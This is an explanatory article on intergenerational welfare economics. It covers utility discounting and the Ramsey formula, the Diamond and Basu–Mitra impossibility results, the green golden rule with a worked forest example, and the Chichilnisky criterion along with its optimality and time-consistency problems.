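# The green golden rule and the Chichilnisky criterion for welfare across generations

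## Why is it hard to weigh the present against the far future?

The green golden rule is the combination of consumption and environmental quality that gives the highest level of welfare a society could keep up forever. *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1993) defined it within a model of economic growth. The paper paired it with what is now called the Chichilnisky criterion, which ranks long-term plans by the usual discounted sum of welfare plus a separate weight on welfare in the very long run.

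The green golden rule and the Chichilnisky criterion both respond to an old problem in welfare economics. Clearing a forest or burying nuclear waste affects people for centuries, so anyone who compares such policies needs a rule for weighing the gains and losses of distant generations against those of people alive now. The two obvious rules are to give later generations less weight and to give every generation the same weight, but both have problems.

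### Discounting utility and discounting consumption

Economists measure how well off people are with a number called *utility*. A *utility stream* is the sequence of utility levels of successive generations, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. Theorists usually let it run forever, since any final date would be arbitrary. To compare two streams, they normally multiply each entry by a *discount factor*, a weight that shrinks with time, and add up the results. If the *utility discount rate* δ is constant, the discount factor for welfare t years ahead is 1/(1 + δ)^t. At δ = 0.5%, welfare a century from now counts for about 61% as much as the same welfare today. Later people's welfare counts for less only because they come later, however rich they are, so δ is also called the "rate of pure time preference". Ranking streams by the weighted sum is called discounted utilitarianism, or undiscounted utilitarianism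 if δ is zero.

Governments mostly discount something else: consumption, measured in money. An extra pound in 2126 may deserve less weight than an extra pound today even if the people of 2126 matter just as much, because they will probably be richer and a pound will do less for them. The Ramsey formula, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, combines the two reasons:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, δ is the utility discount rate, and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per head. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%. At η = 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption grows at rate g, the utility from an extra pound falls at rate ηg. The weight on that utility falls at rate δ, so the value today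 of a future pound falls at rate δ + ηg, which is r.

Until late 2026, the British Treasury used δ = 0.5%, η = 1 and g = 2% (Freeman and Groom 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*). With these values, the formula gives 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 2.5%, to which the Treasury added 1% for the risk of catastrophe. At 2.5%, a pound received in a hundred years is worth about 8 pence now. Most of that fall comes from growth, because pure time preference alone would leave 61 pence.

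A person can therefore reject pure time preference and still discount money at a substantial rate. Conversely, Heal argued that the consumption discount rate for environmental projects can be zero even when δ is positive. The formula allows this because g is negative wherever people expect to have less of something in the future, and a negative g would offset δ.

### What compounding does over centuries

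Even a small yearly discount rate has a very large effect over long periods. World output in the early 1990s was about $25 trillion a year. Discounted over two hundred years at 5%, one year of that output is worth about $1.4 billion, because 1.05 to the power of 200 is about 17,300. Beltratti and colleagues used this example but mistakenly put the result at a few hundred thousand dollars, the price of a good apartment. Reaching $300,000 at 5% would take about 375 years.

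Even after the correction, a planner who applied the 5% rate mechanically would pay at most $1.4 billion today to save a full year of world output two centuries from now. Beltratti and colleagues observed that people do worry about global warming, nuclear waste and the loss of species, and that governments consider spending heavily on them. They inferred that discounted utilitarianism does not capture part of this concern.

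The example stretches the Ramsey formula, which values small changes along a path on which people grow steadily richer. Losing a whole year's output is a large change. For a similar reason, Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard rate for the largest and longest projects, and would have officials calculate the effects on welfare explicitly. That calculation still needs a value for δ, so it doesn't avoid the problem.

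### Why equal weights are no easy way out

If the planner sets δ to zero and adds up utilities over an infinite future, the sum usually has no finite value. A stream that gives every generation 1 unit of utility adds up to infinity, and so does a stream that gives every generation 2 units, although everyone is better off in the second. Discounting removes this problem, because the shrinking weights keep the total finite as long as utility is bounded.

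Equal weights can also leave the planner with no best plan. This happens when a society lives off a fixed stock of a non-renewable resource, which Endress, Pongkijvorasin and colleagues (2013) call the "cake-eating problem" in *Intergenerational Equity with Individual Impatience in an OLG Model*. With δ = 0, however little the first generation consumes, consuming less would be better because it leaves more for the infinitely many generations after it. But if every generation follows this reasoning to the limit, nobody consumes anything. A positive δ gives a best plan, but under it the consumption of later generations falls towards zero.

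One might hope that some cleverer formula than a sum would treat generations equally and still give sensible answers. A series of theorems limits that hope. They rest on two conditions:

- *Anonymity*: swapping the utility levels of any two generations leaves a stream exactly as good as before.
- *Strong Pareto*: if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the stream is strictly better.

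Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no ranking can satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto and also be continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes in everyone's utility never make the ranking jump. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that, even without continuity, no rule that assigns each infinite stream a number, with better streams getting higher numbers, can satisfy both conditions. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, point out that this is true even if each generation's utility can take only two values, say 0 and 1.

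The proof shows that the scores would need more separate gaps between them than the number line can hold. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in some order. For each real number s between 0 and 1, there is a stream in which generation n gets utility 1 if the nth fraction is below s, and 0 otherwise. Raising one generation in this stream from 0 to 1 gives an improved copy. By strong Pareto the copy has a higher score, so each s has a gap between two scores. For any larger number t, infinitely many fractions lie between s and t, so the stream for t has infinitely many extra 1s. If the generation raised in the improved copy for s has a 0 in the stream for t, anonymity allows us to move its 1 to one of these extra positions without changing the copy's score. The stream for t therefore has a higher score than the improved copy for s, and the two gaps cannot overlap. Every gap contains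 a fraction, and no two gaps share one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

Ranking outcomes without assigning them numbers does not help much in practice. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist, but his proof depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without showing how to build them. William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that no such ranking can be written down explicitly, so a government could not use one.

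Relaxing one of the conditions makes more rules possible. Basu and Mitra found a numerical rule that satisfies anonymity and a weaker form of Pareto, which requires a higher score only when every generation gains. Chichilnisky gives up anonymity instead, and requires only that neither the present nor the far future alone determine the ranking.

### The dispute over pure time preference

The theorems show that treating all generations perfectly equally requires giving up something else desirable, but they do not determine what δ should be. Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether to accept that trade-off.

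Dubey and colleagues quote Ramsey, who worked out the theory of optimal saving in 1928, as calling the discounting of later utility "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. The Oxford economist Roy Harrod called it "the conquest of reason by passion". The philosopher John Broome and the economist William Cline applied the argument to global warming and defended a zero discount rate there. They all object to discounting because a person's date of birth, like their place of birth, seems to be no reason for their suffering to matter less. Heal has called δ the rate of intergenerational discrimination.

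Kenneth Arrow replied, in an argument Partha Dasgupta also developed, that weighting generations equally places too great a burden on the people who happen to live first. If every later generation counts fully, and savings today benefit all of them, the present generation should save a very large share of its income. Endress and colleagues report that with δ = 0 and η of 1.5 or less, the first generation must save at least two thirds. Such a number can be derived from a simple case in which all output is the return on capital, at a constant rate r. A society that saves a share s of its output then grows at rate g = sr. With δ = 0, the Ramsey formula becomes r = ηsr, so s = 1/η. The saving rate is two thirds at η = 1.5, and all output is saved at η = 1.

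The same equation shows how much the argument depends on η. Dasgupta has suggested values between 2 and 4, which lower the saving rate to between a half and a quarter. That is still high by the standards of most countries, but no longer absurd. Endress and colleagues argue that η should express how much inequality between generations a planner will tolerate, so it should not be inferred from how individuals behave. Arrow's objection seems strongest against combining δ = 0 with a low η, and much weaker against zero discounting alone.

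William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built some of the first economic models of climate change, wants the discount rate to agree with observed interest and saving rates, because money spent on one project could have earned a return elsewhere. If ordinary investments yield 5%, a climate project that yields 2% leaves our descendants worse off than they could have been, provided that somebody makes the alternative investment and passes on the proceeds. The British government's Stern Review of 2006 instead set δ = 0.1% on ethical grounds. Richard Howarth objects to the market approach because facts about how people behave do not by themselves establish what we owe to others. Market rates also reflect how people trade off earlier and later parts of their own lives. In the model of Endress and colleagues, a planner can respect that impatience without discounting the welfare of later generations.

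Tjalling Koopmans's work on the axioms of choice over time, from 1960 onwards, showed that some plausible-looking conditions on the ranking of infinite streams imply a degree of impatience. Economists often cite this work in defence of discounting, but in 1965 Koopmans stated "an ethical preference for neutrality" between generations. He accepted that neutrality may be unavailable in some models, which is different from claiming that later people matter less.

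### What experts and governments choose

In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on the rate for discounting risk-free public projects. The median recommendation was 2%, which more than three quarters of the experts found acceptable. In the working-paper version, the mean was 2.27% and answers ranged from 0 to 10%. Over 90% of the experts would accept some rate between 1% and 3%, according to a fuller abstract of the paper.

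There was less agreement about δ. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%, in the passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) excerpted. A mean so far above the median points to a minority with much higher rates. Most of the experts also departed from the simple Ramsey formula when they recommended an overall rate, so their consensus around 2% does not reflect a shared theory. And the differences in δ, which look slight, matter a great deal over long periods:

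| Utility discount rate δ | Who uses or favours it | Weight on welfare in 100 years | In 200 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ramsey; most common survey answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | Stern Review | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.5% | Survey median; Freeman and Groom | 61% | 37% | 8% |
| 1.1% | Survey mean | 33% | 11% | 0.4% |

HM Treasury updated its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, cutting the headline rate for consumption from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). British departments must follow the Treasury's manual, *The Green Book* (2013), when they propose significant public spending. The change followed a review by Freeman and Groom, who had both worked on the expert survey. They kept δ at 0.5%, raised η to 1.25, lowered g to 1.5% and subtracted 0.5% for the chance of rare economic disasters, which gives 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields,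 expert opinion and foreign practice, they settled on 2% and added 1% for the ordinary risk of public projects.

They recommended lower discount rates of 2.5% for benefits from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. Beyond 125 years they recommended no standard rate, because small errors in the rate compound until they dominate the result. They also advised the Treasury to stop running a second calculation with δ = 0 for long-lived projects. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers could discuss fairness between generations separately.

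### The golden rule of growth

Another approach avoids choosing δ. In 1961 Edmund Phelps asked which pattern of growth gives the highest consumption per head that a society can maintain indefinitely. He called the answer the golden rule, because each generation saves the share of its income that it would have wanted earlier generations to save for it.

Take the simplest version, with a constant population and no technical progress. Each person works with an amount of capital k, which produces output f(k). A fraction d of the capital wears out every year, and people must replace it if k is to stay the same. What they can consume year after year is therefore

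c = f(k) − dk.

More capital raises output, but more of that output must then go to replacing worn-out machines. Consumption is highest where one more unit of capital adds just enough output to cover its own wear, that is, where f′(k) = d.

A society that discounts utility stops short of this point, accumulating capital only until f′(k) = d + δ, because it demands an extra return for waiting. If output is the cube root of k and 5% of capital wears out each year, permanent consumption ends up about 12% below the golden-rule level when δ = 5%, but only about 0.3% below it when δ = 0.5%.

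Koopmans also used the golden rule to handle zero discounting, by adding up each generation's difference from golden-rule utility. This total is finite for plans that approach the golden rule fast enough, so he could compare those plans with equal weight on every generation. If a plan approaches the golden rule too slowly, or settles permanently at a lower level, its shortfalls add up without limit. All such plans score minus infinity, even if one generation in them gains, so the method does not contradict the theorem of Basu and Mitra.

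Phelps's rule identifies the best level of consumption to sustain, but not how fast to reach it or how much earlier generations should give up to get there. It also counts only consumption, so a society that had turned every forest into farmland could satisfy it. Beltratti and colleagues sought to address this by replacing the highest sustainable consumption with the highest sustainable utility, for people who value forests as well as consumption.

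## What is the green golden rule, and how is it derived?

Beltratti and colleagues wanted to find the highest utility that a society can sustain, so they needed a model in which consumption uses up something people value. They built one with two stocks, capital and the environment, and published a short version in *Economics Letters* as *The Green Golden-Rule* (1995).

### The model

Utility at any moment is U(C, A). C is consumption of a manufactured good, and A is the environmental stock: the amount of a self-renewing natural asset, such as a rainforest. People value the forest for its own sake, so utility depends on A as well as on C. Firms produce F(k, A) units of the good from capital k and the environment, and whatever people do not consume becomes new capital. The two stocks therefore change as follows:

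change in k = F(k, A) − C

change in A = R(A) − aC

The renewal function R(A) gives the forest's regrowth when its size is A, and a is the damage done by each unit of consumption. A forest that has vanished cannot regrow, so R(0) = 0. Regrowth at first increases with the size of the forest, because more trees produce more seedlings, then declines as the trees run out of space. The peak regrowth is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that people can take forever. The model also allows for a threshold size below which nothing regrows.

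Output depends on the size of the environmental stock, not on how much of it firms use up. The model therefore describes the climate or biodiversity better than it describes oil or iron ore.

### Deriving the rule

A society can consume more than the environment replaces for a while, but only by shrinking the stock. To consume the same amount forever, it must keep A constant, which requires R(A) = aC. Many combinations of consumption and environment satisfy this equation, and the green golden rule is the one that people like best:

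maximize U(C, A) subject to R(A) = aC

Capital no longer appears in the problem. Only the utility that society eventually sustains matters here, so society has unlimited time to build the machines it needs, and in this model machines never wear out. The argument assumes, however, that enough capital can raise output to whatever level the environment permits. If output per unit of environment is capped at a low level, some combinations remain impossible however long people save.

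Capital also matters if firms use the harvested resource as an input, as builders use timber. With more machines, firms may get more goods out of the same timber. If this continued without limit, there would be no highest sustainable consumption and usually no green golden rule. Chichilnisky, Beltratti and Heal (1998), who studied this case in *Sustainable use of renewable resources*, therefore assumed that, for any given input of the resource, extra capital eventually adds nothing to output. For energy, this follows from the second law of thermodynamics.

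In the original model, the solution takes one step of calculus. Sustainable consumption is C = R(A)/a, so one more unit of forest changes it by R′(A)/a, where R′(A) is the slope of the renewal function. Writing U_C and U_A for the extra utility from one more unit of consumption and of forest, the total effect on utility is U_C × R′(A)/a + U_A. At the best combination this effect is zero, which gives

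U_A/U_C = −R′(A)/a

The left side is the amount of consumption that people would be willing to give up for one more unit of forest. The right side is the amount they would have to give up every year to keep that extra unit. On a graph, an indifference curve joins equally good combinations of consumption and forest. The curve of sustainable combinations just touches the highest indifference curve it can reach.

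The condition also shows why the forest should be larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The slope of the renewal function is zero at its peak, so enlarging the forest slightly from there barely reduces consumption. People who value the forest will keep enlarging it until the lost consumption matters as much to them as the extra trees. If they did not value the forest, U_A would be zero and they would stop at the peak, which is the counterpart of Phelps's golden rule. Beltratti and colleagues allow for people who have had enough nature, noting that one can imagine "too much rainforest". For such people, the best stock could be at the peak or below it.

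### A worked example

Beltratti and colleagues illustrated the rule with a simpler economy that has no capital, in which people either harvest the forest or let it grow. Each unit harvested removes one unit of forest, so a = 1. Utility and renewal are

U = ln C + γ ln A

R(A) = rA(1 − A/K)

γ is the weight people place on the forest relative to consumption. K is the carrying capacity, the largest forest the land can support, and r is the growth rate of a very small forest. This logistic renewal function peaks when the forest is at half its carrying capacity.

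Substituting C = R(A) into the utility function leaves (1 + γ) ln A + ln(1 − A/K), plus a constant. This is highest when (1 + γ)/A = 1/(K − A), so the green golden rule stock is

A = K(1 + γ)/(2 + γ)

A planner who discounts utility reaches a different steady state. Suppose people leave one more unit of forest standing. They lose U_C now, but they enjoy the extra forest from then on, and the extra forest itself grows at rate R′(A). Discounted at rate δ, the gain is worth U_A/(δ − R′(A)). The planner stops when the loss equals the gain, which means that U_A/U_C = δ − R′(A). At δ = 0 this is the green golden rule. With a positive δ, the stock is

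A = K(1 + γ − δ/r)/(2 + γ)

The table uses K = 100, r = 0.05 and γ = 0.5. Utility has no natural unit, so the last column shows how much consumption would have to rise, with the forest unchanged, to make people as well off as under the green golden rule.

| Steady state | Forest | Consumption | Utility | Extra consumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green golden rule | 60 | 1.200 | 2.229 | – |
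| Discounting at 1% | 52 | 1.248 | 2.197 | 3.3% |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 50 | 1.250 | 2.179 | 5.2% |
| Discounting at 3% | 36 | 1.152 | 1.933 | 34% |

At a discount rate of 1%, people consume slightly more and have a somewhat smaller forest. At 3%, they have less of both, with consumption of 1.152 a year. A forest of 64 would regrow by that amount each year, so later generations could consume as much and have nearly twice as much forest. The planner accepts the smaller forest because earlier generations gain by consuming the extra trees. At 7.5% or more, the forest shrinks towards nothing.

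The larger stock is also safer. A forest of 60 and a forest of 40 can both sustain a harvest of 1.2 a year. If a fire reduces the larger forest to 58, it regrows by about 1.22 a year and recovers. The smaller forest, reduced to 38, regrows by only 1.18, so the same harvest shrinks it further each year until it collapses. Chichilnisky and colleagues showed that, under a fixed harvest, only stocks above the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield are stable.

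### When does a discounting planner keep a large stock?

Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?* (1997), stated that the stock exceeds the maximum sustainable yield under discounting as well, as an "obvious consequence" of people valuing it for its own sake. The example shows that this is not always true, since a planner who discounts at 3% keeps a forest of only 36, well below 50. Setting the formula for the discounted stock above K/2 gives the condition

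γ > 2δ/r

At δ = 1% the right side is 0.4, so a weight of 0.5 on the forest is enough. At δ = 3% it is 1.2, so that weight would have to more than double. Beltratti and colleagues derived this condition in 1993, and the 1998 chapter limits the claim to sufficiently low discount rates.

Ordinary parameter values can fail the test by a wide margin. Colapinto, Liuzzi and Marsiglio (2015), in *Sustainability and intertemporal equity*, used the same renewal function with a growth rate of 0.05, a discount rate of 0.04 and a weight of 0.2 on the environment, all taken from earlier studies. The weight would have to exceed 1.6 to pass the test. With their values, the discounted steady state is about 18% of carrying capacity, while the green golden rule stock is about 55%.

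In the full model with capital, however, discounting can lead to a larger environmental stock. An impatient society builds fewer machines, because it invests only until the return on capital equals δ, so it produces less from each unit of environment. In a steady state, output must match what the environment can replace, and lower output per unit can bring the two into balance at a larger stock. Beltratti and colleagues found that, in some versions of the model, no steady state with a surviving environment exists unless the discount rate is high enough, a result they called surprising at first sight. The harm from discounting in the forest example therefore depends partly on leaving capital out.

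### The turnpike result

The green golden rule describes what a society can sustain forever, but no society will last forever. Chichilnisky addressed this by considering a planner who gives equal weight to every generation up to a fixed final date and none to anyone later. The planner can add up utilities because the total is finite. The best plan runs the stock down to zero by the final date, since a forest left standing then would benefit no generation the planner counts. This plan therefore does not follow the green golden rule throughout.

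For most of a long plan, however, the economy stays close to the green golden rule. If the forest starts below the rule's level, people first let it grow, then hold it near that level and consume it only as the final date approaches. The later the final date, the more time they spend near the rule. Economists call this a turnpike property, because drivers on a long journey join a motorway, stay on it for most of the trip and leave it near their destination.

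Moving to the green golden rule and away from it again loses a limited amount of utility, while staying at a worse combination loses some every year. The move may not be worthwhile over a short period, but over a long enough one the yearly losses add up to more than the loss from moving, so the time spent far from the rule stays limited even as the plan gets longer.

This pattern also occurs outside forestry. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) traces early observations of it to economic work by Ramsey in 1928 and John von Neumann in 1938. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2025) describes it as a property of a wide class of long-horizon planning problems. In a simple investment example in *Dissipativity and optimal control* (2021), the best plans for horizons of 5 to 19 periods keep wealth near 2.23 most of the time and spend everything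 by the end.

The turnpike result gives some support to the green golden rule as a guide for a society with a long but finite future, but it depends on equal weights. If the planner discounts at a constant positive rate, the best path settles at the discounted steady state instead of the green golden rule. In the forest example with 3% discounting, a long plan would keep the forest near 36 rather than 60.

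### Maximin and the cost of getting there

The maximin rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, is another way to be fair to later generations. It makes the worst-off generation as well off as possible. Like the green golden rule, it involves no discount rate, but it can keep a poor society poor.

Suppose the forest in the example has shrunk to 20. It regrows by 0.8 a year, and if people consume exactly that, every generation has the same utility. Consuming less for a time would enlarge the forest and benefit all later generations, but the first generation would be worse off than it needs to be, and under maximin no gain to others can compensate for that. The forest therefore stays at 20 forever, even though people there would need 2.6 times as much consumption to be as well off as people at the green golden rule. Chichilnisky and colleagues proved that this happens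 from any starting stock below the green golden rule level. Robert Solow and others had found a similar problem with capital, in which a society that begins with few machines may never accumulate more.

The green golden rule avoids the trap because it places no weight on the generations who consume less during the recovery, but this is also its main weakness as a guide to policy. Suppose a society has a forest of 36 and consumes all the regrowth, 1.152 a year. If it halves its consumption, the forest reaches 60 in about 37 years. If it cuts consumption only to 1, this takes about 109 years. It could also wait ten thousand years before cutting consumption. All these plans end at the same combination of consumption and forest, so the rule ranks them as equally good. Chichilnisky and colleagues acknowledged this as "a weakness", since some paths to the green golden rule provide far more utility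 along the way than others.

Colapinto and colleagues concluded from simulations that ignoring all utility before the long run gives higher social welfare than discounting does. Their comparison does not support this, because they measured welfare under the green golden rule by the utility of a single year, but welfare under discounting by a sum over about a hundred years. Their utility formula gives negative numbers at the levels of consumption that their resource can support, so the sum would be lower than the single year's utility even if people were better off in every year under discounting.

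A planner can choose among the paths by also counting the utility of the generations along the way. Colapinto and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Le Kama, who ranked paths by their total shortfall from green golden rule utility, much as Koopmans had done with Phelps's rule. The best path under this ranking converges to the green golden rule. But the ranking sets δ = 0, so Arrow's objection about the burden on the first generations applies.

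## How does the Chichilnisky criterion balance present and future, and can it be followed?

The green golden rule gives no weight to the path to the long run, while discounting gives almost no weight to the long run. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), Chichilnisky looked for criteria that account for both.

### The two axioms

Chichilnisky considers infinite streams in which every generation's utility lies between 0 and 1. A criterion must give each stream a number and satisfy strong Pareto. It must also satisfy two axioms:

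- *No dictatorship of the present.* A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a date after which we can change everyone's utility in both streams, in any way we like, without altering the ranking.
- *No dictatorship of the future.* A criterion is a dictatorship of the future if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, we can change the utilities of any finite number of early generations in both streams without altering the ranking.

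A discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present. Suppose δ = 1% and one stream leads another by 1% of the highest possible score. The generations after year 533 together carry less than half a percent of the total weight. Even if we give all of them the lowest utility in the leading stream and the highest in the other, the leading stream still scores higher. A smaller lead or a lower discount rate makes that date later, but for any positive rate there is a date after which changes in utility can't reverse the ranking.

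This argument works only if utility has an upper limit. Without one, we could reverse the ranking by making some distant generation well enough off. The word "dictatorship" overstates the neglect of later generations, since a gain to any generation, however distant, still raises the discounted sum. The date after which changes can't reverse the ranking depends on the two streams being compared, so there is no fixed date after which people stop counting.

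The long-run average of utility is a dictatorship of the future. If we change the utilities of the first million generations, the average over the first T generations moves by at most a million divided by T, which approaches zero as T grows. Strong Pareto already excludes this kind of criterion, because it requires a gain to the first generation alone to count as an improvement. Once strong Pareto is assumed, the axiom against a dictatorship of the present therefore excludes more criteria than the axiom against a dictatorship of the future.

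Chichilnisky showed that seven existing criteria fail her requirements, including one that she had proposed herself in 1977, the satisfaction of basic needs.

| Criterion | What it prefers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | The higher discounted sum | Dictatorship of the present |
| Long-run average | The higher average over an ever longer period | Dictatorship of the future |
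| Lim inf | The higher floor that utility approaches in the long run | Dictatorship of the future |
| Ramsey's criterion | The smaller total shortfall from the best possible utility | Cannot compare streams with infinite shortfalls |
| Overtaking | The stream whose running total eventually stays ahead | Cannot rank streams that keep overtaking each other |
| Rawlsian rule (maximin) | The better-off worst generation | Ignores gains to everyone else |
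| Basic needs | The earlier date from which all generations meet a fixed standard | Ignores gains that do not change the date |

Overtaking cannot rank some pairs of streams. One such pair is the stream 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and so on, with ever longer blocks, and the same stream with 0s and 1s exchanged. Their running totals keep passing each other forever, so neither stream stays ahead.

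### A weighted sum plus a long-run term

With a hundred generations, a planner could give each generation less weight than the one before and then add some extra weight to the hundredth. An infinite stream has no last generation, so Chichilnisky puts the extra weight on the long run itself. She proved that every criterion that meets her requirements, and is also continuous and independent, has the form

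W(u) = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + λ₃u₃ + … + φ(u)

The weights λ are positive and add up to a finite number. The long-run term φ does not change when finitely many generations gain or lose. Independence means that the rate at which the criterion trades one generation's utility against another's does not depend on how well off either generation is.

The proof assigns each group of generations a weight, equal to the criterion's score for the stream that gives the group's members 1 and everyone else 0. Kōsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt had shown that any such system of weights splits into two parts, one that adds up the weights of individual generations and one that gives every finite group a weight of zero. Without the first part, the criterion would be a dictatorship of the future, and without the second, it would be a dictatorship of the present.

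In the version that economists usually apply, the weights fall at a constant rate δ:

W = θ × discounted average of utility + (1 − θ) × long-run utility

The weights in the discounted average add up to 1, so both parts are on the same scale. The axioms allow a θ of 0.999 as well as 0.001, so they do not determine how much the present should give up for the long run.

Chichilnisky illustrated the difference from discounting with a forest that dies out unless people limit their felling early on. Suppose that restraint lowers utility by 0.1 units in each of the first 50 years, and that without it utility is 0.5 units lower in every year from year 150 onwards. At δ = 3%, the early losses lower the discounted average by about 0.08 and the gains after year 150 raise it by only 0.006, so a discounting planner lets the forest die. The Chichilnisky criterion also counts the 0.5 gain in long-run utility,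 so it favours saving the forest whenever θ is below about 0.87.

At a discount rate of 1%, a planner would save this forest even without a long-run term. But at any positive rate, a planner who only discounts would sacrifice some other forest where the damage takes longer to appear.

Markets would not save such forests either. If prices give every bounded stream of goods a finite total value, they must put less and less value on later dates, so they cannot include a separate value for the long run. Chichilnisky concluded that an environmental asset can have a large value under her criterion but a negligible one to an owner who maximises profits.

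### What is long-run utility?

If utility settles at some level, that level is the long-run utility. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on never settles. To cover such cases, Chichilnisky used the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that long-run utility, a linear function on the streams that settle, can be extended to a linear function on all bounded streams. The theorem provides no formula for the extension, and its proof relies on a weak form of the axiom of choice. There are also many possible extensions. Some give the alternating stream a long-run utility of 0.5, while others give it 0 or 1.

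In 1993 Beltratti and colleagues used the lim inf as the long-run term, which can be calculated. Chichilnisky also listed it among the long-run terms covered by her theorem, but it does not belong there because it is not additive. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0… and 0, 1, 0, 1… each have a lim inf of 0, but their sum, 1, 1, 1, 1…, has a lim inf of 1.

A discounted sum plus the lim inf still satisfies both axioms and fails only independence, so an explicit criterion of this kind exists. Its drawback is that it assigns the same long-run utility to a world where half of all generations live well as to one where none do. In most economic models, utility along the best paths converges, so the choice of long-run term makes no difference.

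### Why there is usually no best plan

In the previous section's example of a forest that can regrow, a planner who discounts at δ = 3% keeps the stock at 36, while the green golden rule stock is 60. Moving from 36 to 60 eventually raises utility by about 0.3 units a year, so at θ = 0.5 it adds about 0.15 to the score through the long-run term.

The move also lowers the discounted term, because people must consume less while the forest grows, and the planner has already chosen the stock that is best on the discounted measure. If they start in T years rather than today, this loss is multiplied by e^(−δT). It falls to 5% of its present size after a hundred years and 0.25% after two hundred. The gain to the long-run term stays the same however long they wait, because only the final level matters. Waiting another year is therefore always better, but a society that waits forever never gains the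 0.15. The score can get as close as we like to its upper limit without reaching it.

Asheim and Ekeland (2015), in *Resource Conservation across Generations in a Ramsey-Chichilnisky Model*, proved that no plan is optimal under the criterion in a standard growth model with a single stock. A plan that ends at the discounted steady state can be improved by moving to a larger stock in the distant future, and a plan that ends anywhere else can be improved by following the discounted plan for longer first.

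The problem arises because people can postpone conservation and rebuild the stock later, which they cannot do if the damage is irreversible. For an exhaustible resource that people value for its own sake, a best plan exists, and Chichilnisky reports that the amount it preserves depends on the weight given to the long run. If people care only about consuming the resource, the best plan is the same as under discounting, because the highest consumption they can sustain forever is zero.

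For renewable resources, Chichilnisky replied that the constant discount rate causes the problem. In her model, a best plan exists if and only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time, and this plan approaches the green golden rule. The lower the rate, the closer the discounted steady state is to the green golden rule. When the rate falls to zero, the discounted plan therefore approaches the green golden rule on its own, and there is no gain from postponing the move to it.

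This solution makes the long-run term redundant. Because the discount rate falls, the plan that maximises the discounted part already reaches the highest sustainable utility, so it remains the best plan whatever the value of θ.

Chichilnisky defended falling discount rates with evidence from experiments on how people make choices, which she called tentative. In these experiments, people discount at 15% or more over periods of up to five years, about 5% over thirty to fifty years, and about 2% over a century. She compared this pattern to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, according to which people notice a change in sound or light less when the existing level is higher. Likewise, one more year of delay may matter less when the delay is already long.

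The corresponding weight on utility t years ahead is t^(−n), which gives a discount rate of n/t. At n = 2, the rate is 5% after forty years and 2% after a hundred. The weights have a finite total only if n is greater than 1, although Chichilnisky stated that they do for any positive n.

### Why later generations would change the plan

Even when a best plan exists, later generations may not want to carry it out. Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, illustrate this with a planner who chooses today between two consumption streams that both begin at a future date. If the planner discounts at a constant rate, waiting until that date multiplies the value of both streams by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. With most other weights, the ranking can reverse.

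Under the Chichilnisky criterion, the weight on a given year rises as the year approaches, but the weight on the long run stays at 1 − θ. Suppose people decide to let the forest recover in a hundred years. At δ = 3%, the sacrifice this requires counts for 5% of its full value when they make the plan, but counts in full when the year arrives. The generation alive then faces the same choice as its ancestors and, by the same reasoning, would prefer to wait another hundred years. If every generation postpones the recovery, the forest stays at 36 forever, despite the weight on the long run.

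A falling discount rate causes a similar problem if each generation measures time from its own date. A planner today may discount the years around 2126 at 2%, but the people of 2126 would discount those same years at the high short-term rates. The generations could all follow one schedule of weights for calendar years, but later generations would then have to accept weights that the first one chose.

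The same difficulty arises in group decisions. Asheim and Ekeland cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv about groups whose members discount the future at different rates. Such a group makes time-inconsistent choices if it respects unanimous preferences and no single member decides everything. The Chichilnisky criterion resembles a committee in which one member discounts the future and another does not.

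### Generations as players in a game

No generation can bind later ones, so Asheim and Ekeland asked what would happen if every generation held Chichilnisky preferences and acted on its own. In their model, society has one stock k, which could be capital or a natural resource, and it produces output f(k). People consume some of the output and add the rest to the stock. Each extra unit of stock raises output, but by less than the one before. Utility depends only on consumption, so the model has no green golden rule of the kind derived earlier.

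Each generation controls consumption for a very short time. It expects later generations to follow a rule that links consumption to the size of the stock, and the rule is an equilibrium if no generation gains by briefly departing from it. What happens depends on the stock's marginal productivity f′(k), the extra yearly output from one more unit. With δ = 3% and θ = 0.5, there are three cases:

| Marginal productivity of the inherited stock | What the generations do | Under discounting alone |
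|---|---|---|
| Above 3% | Build the stock up until productivity falls to 3% | The same |
| Between 3% and 1.5% | Keep the stock as it is | Run it down to the 3% level |
| Below 1.5% | Run it down until productivity rises to 1.5% | Run it down to the 3% level |

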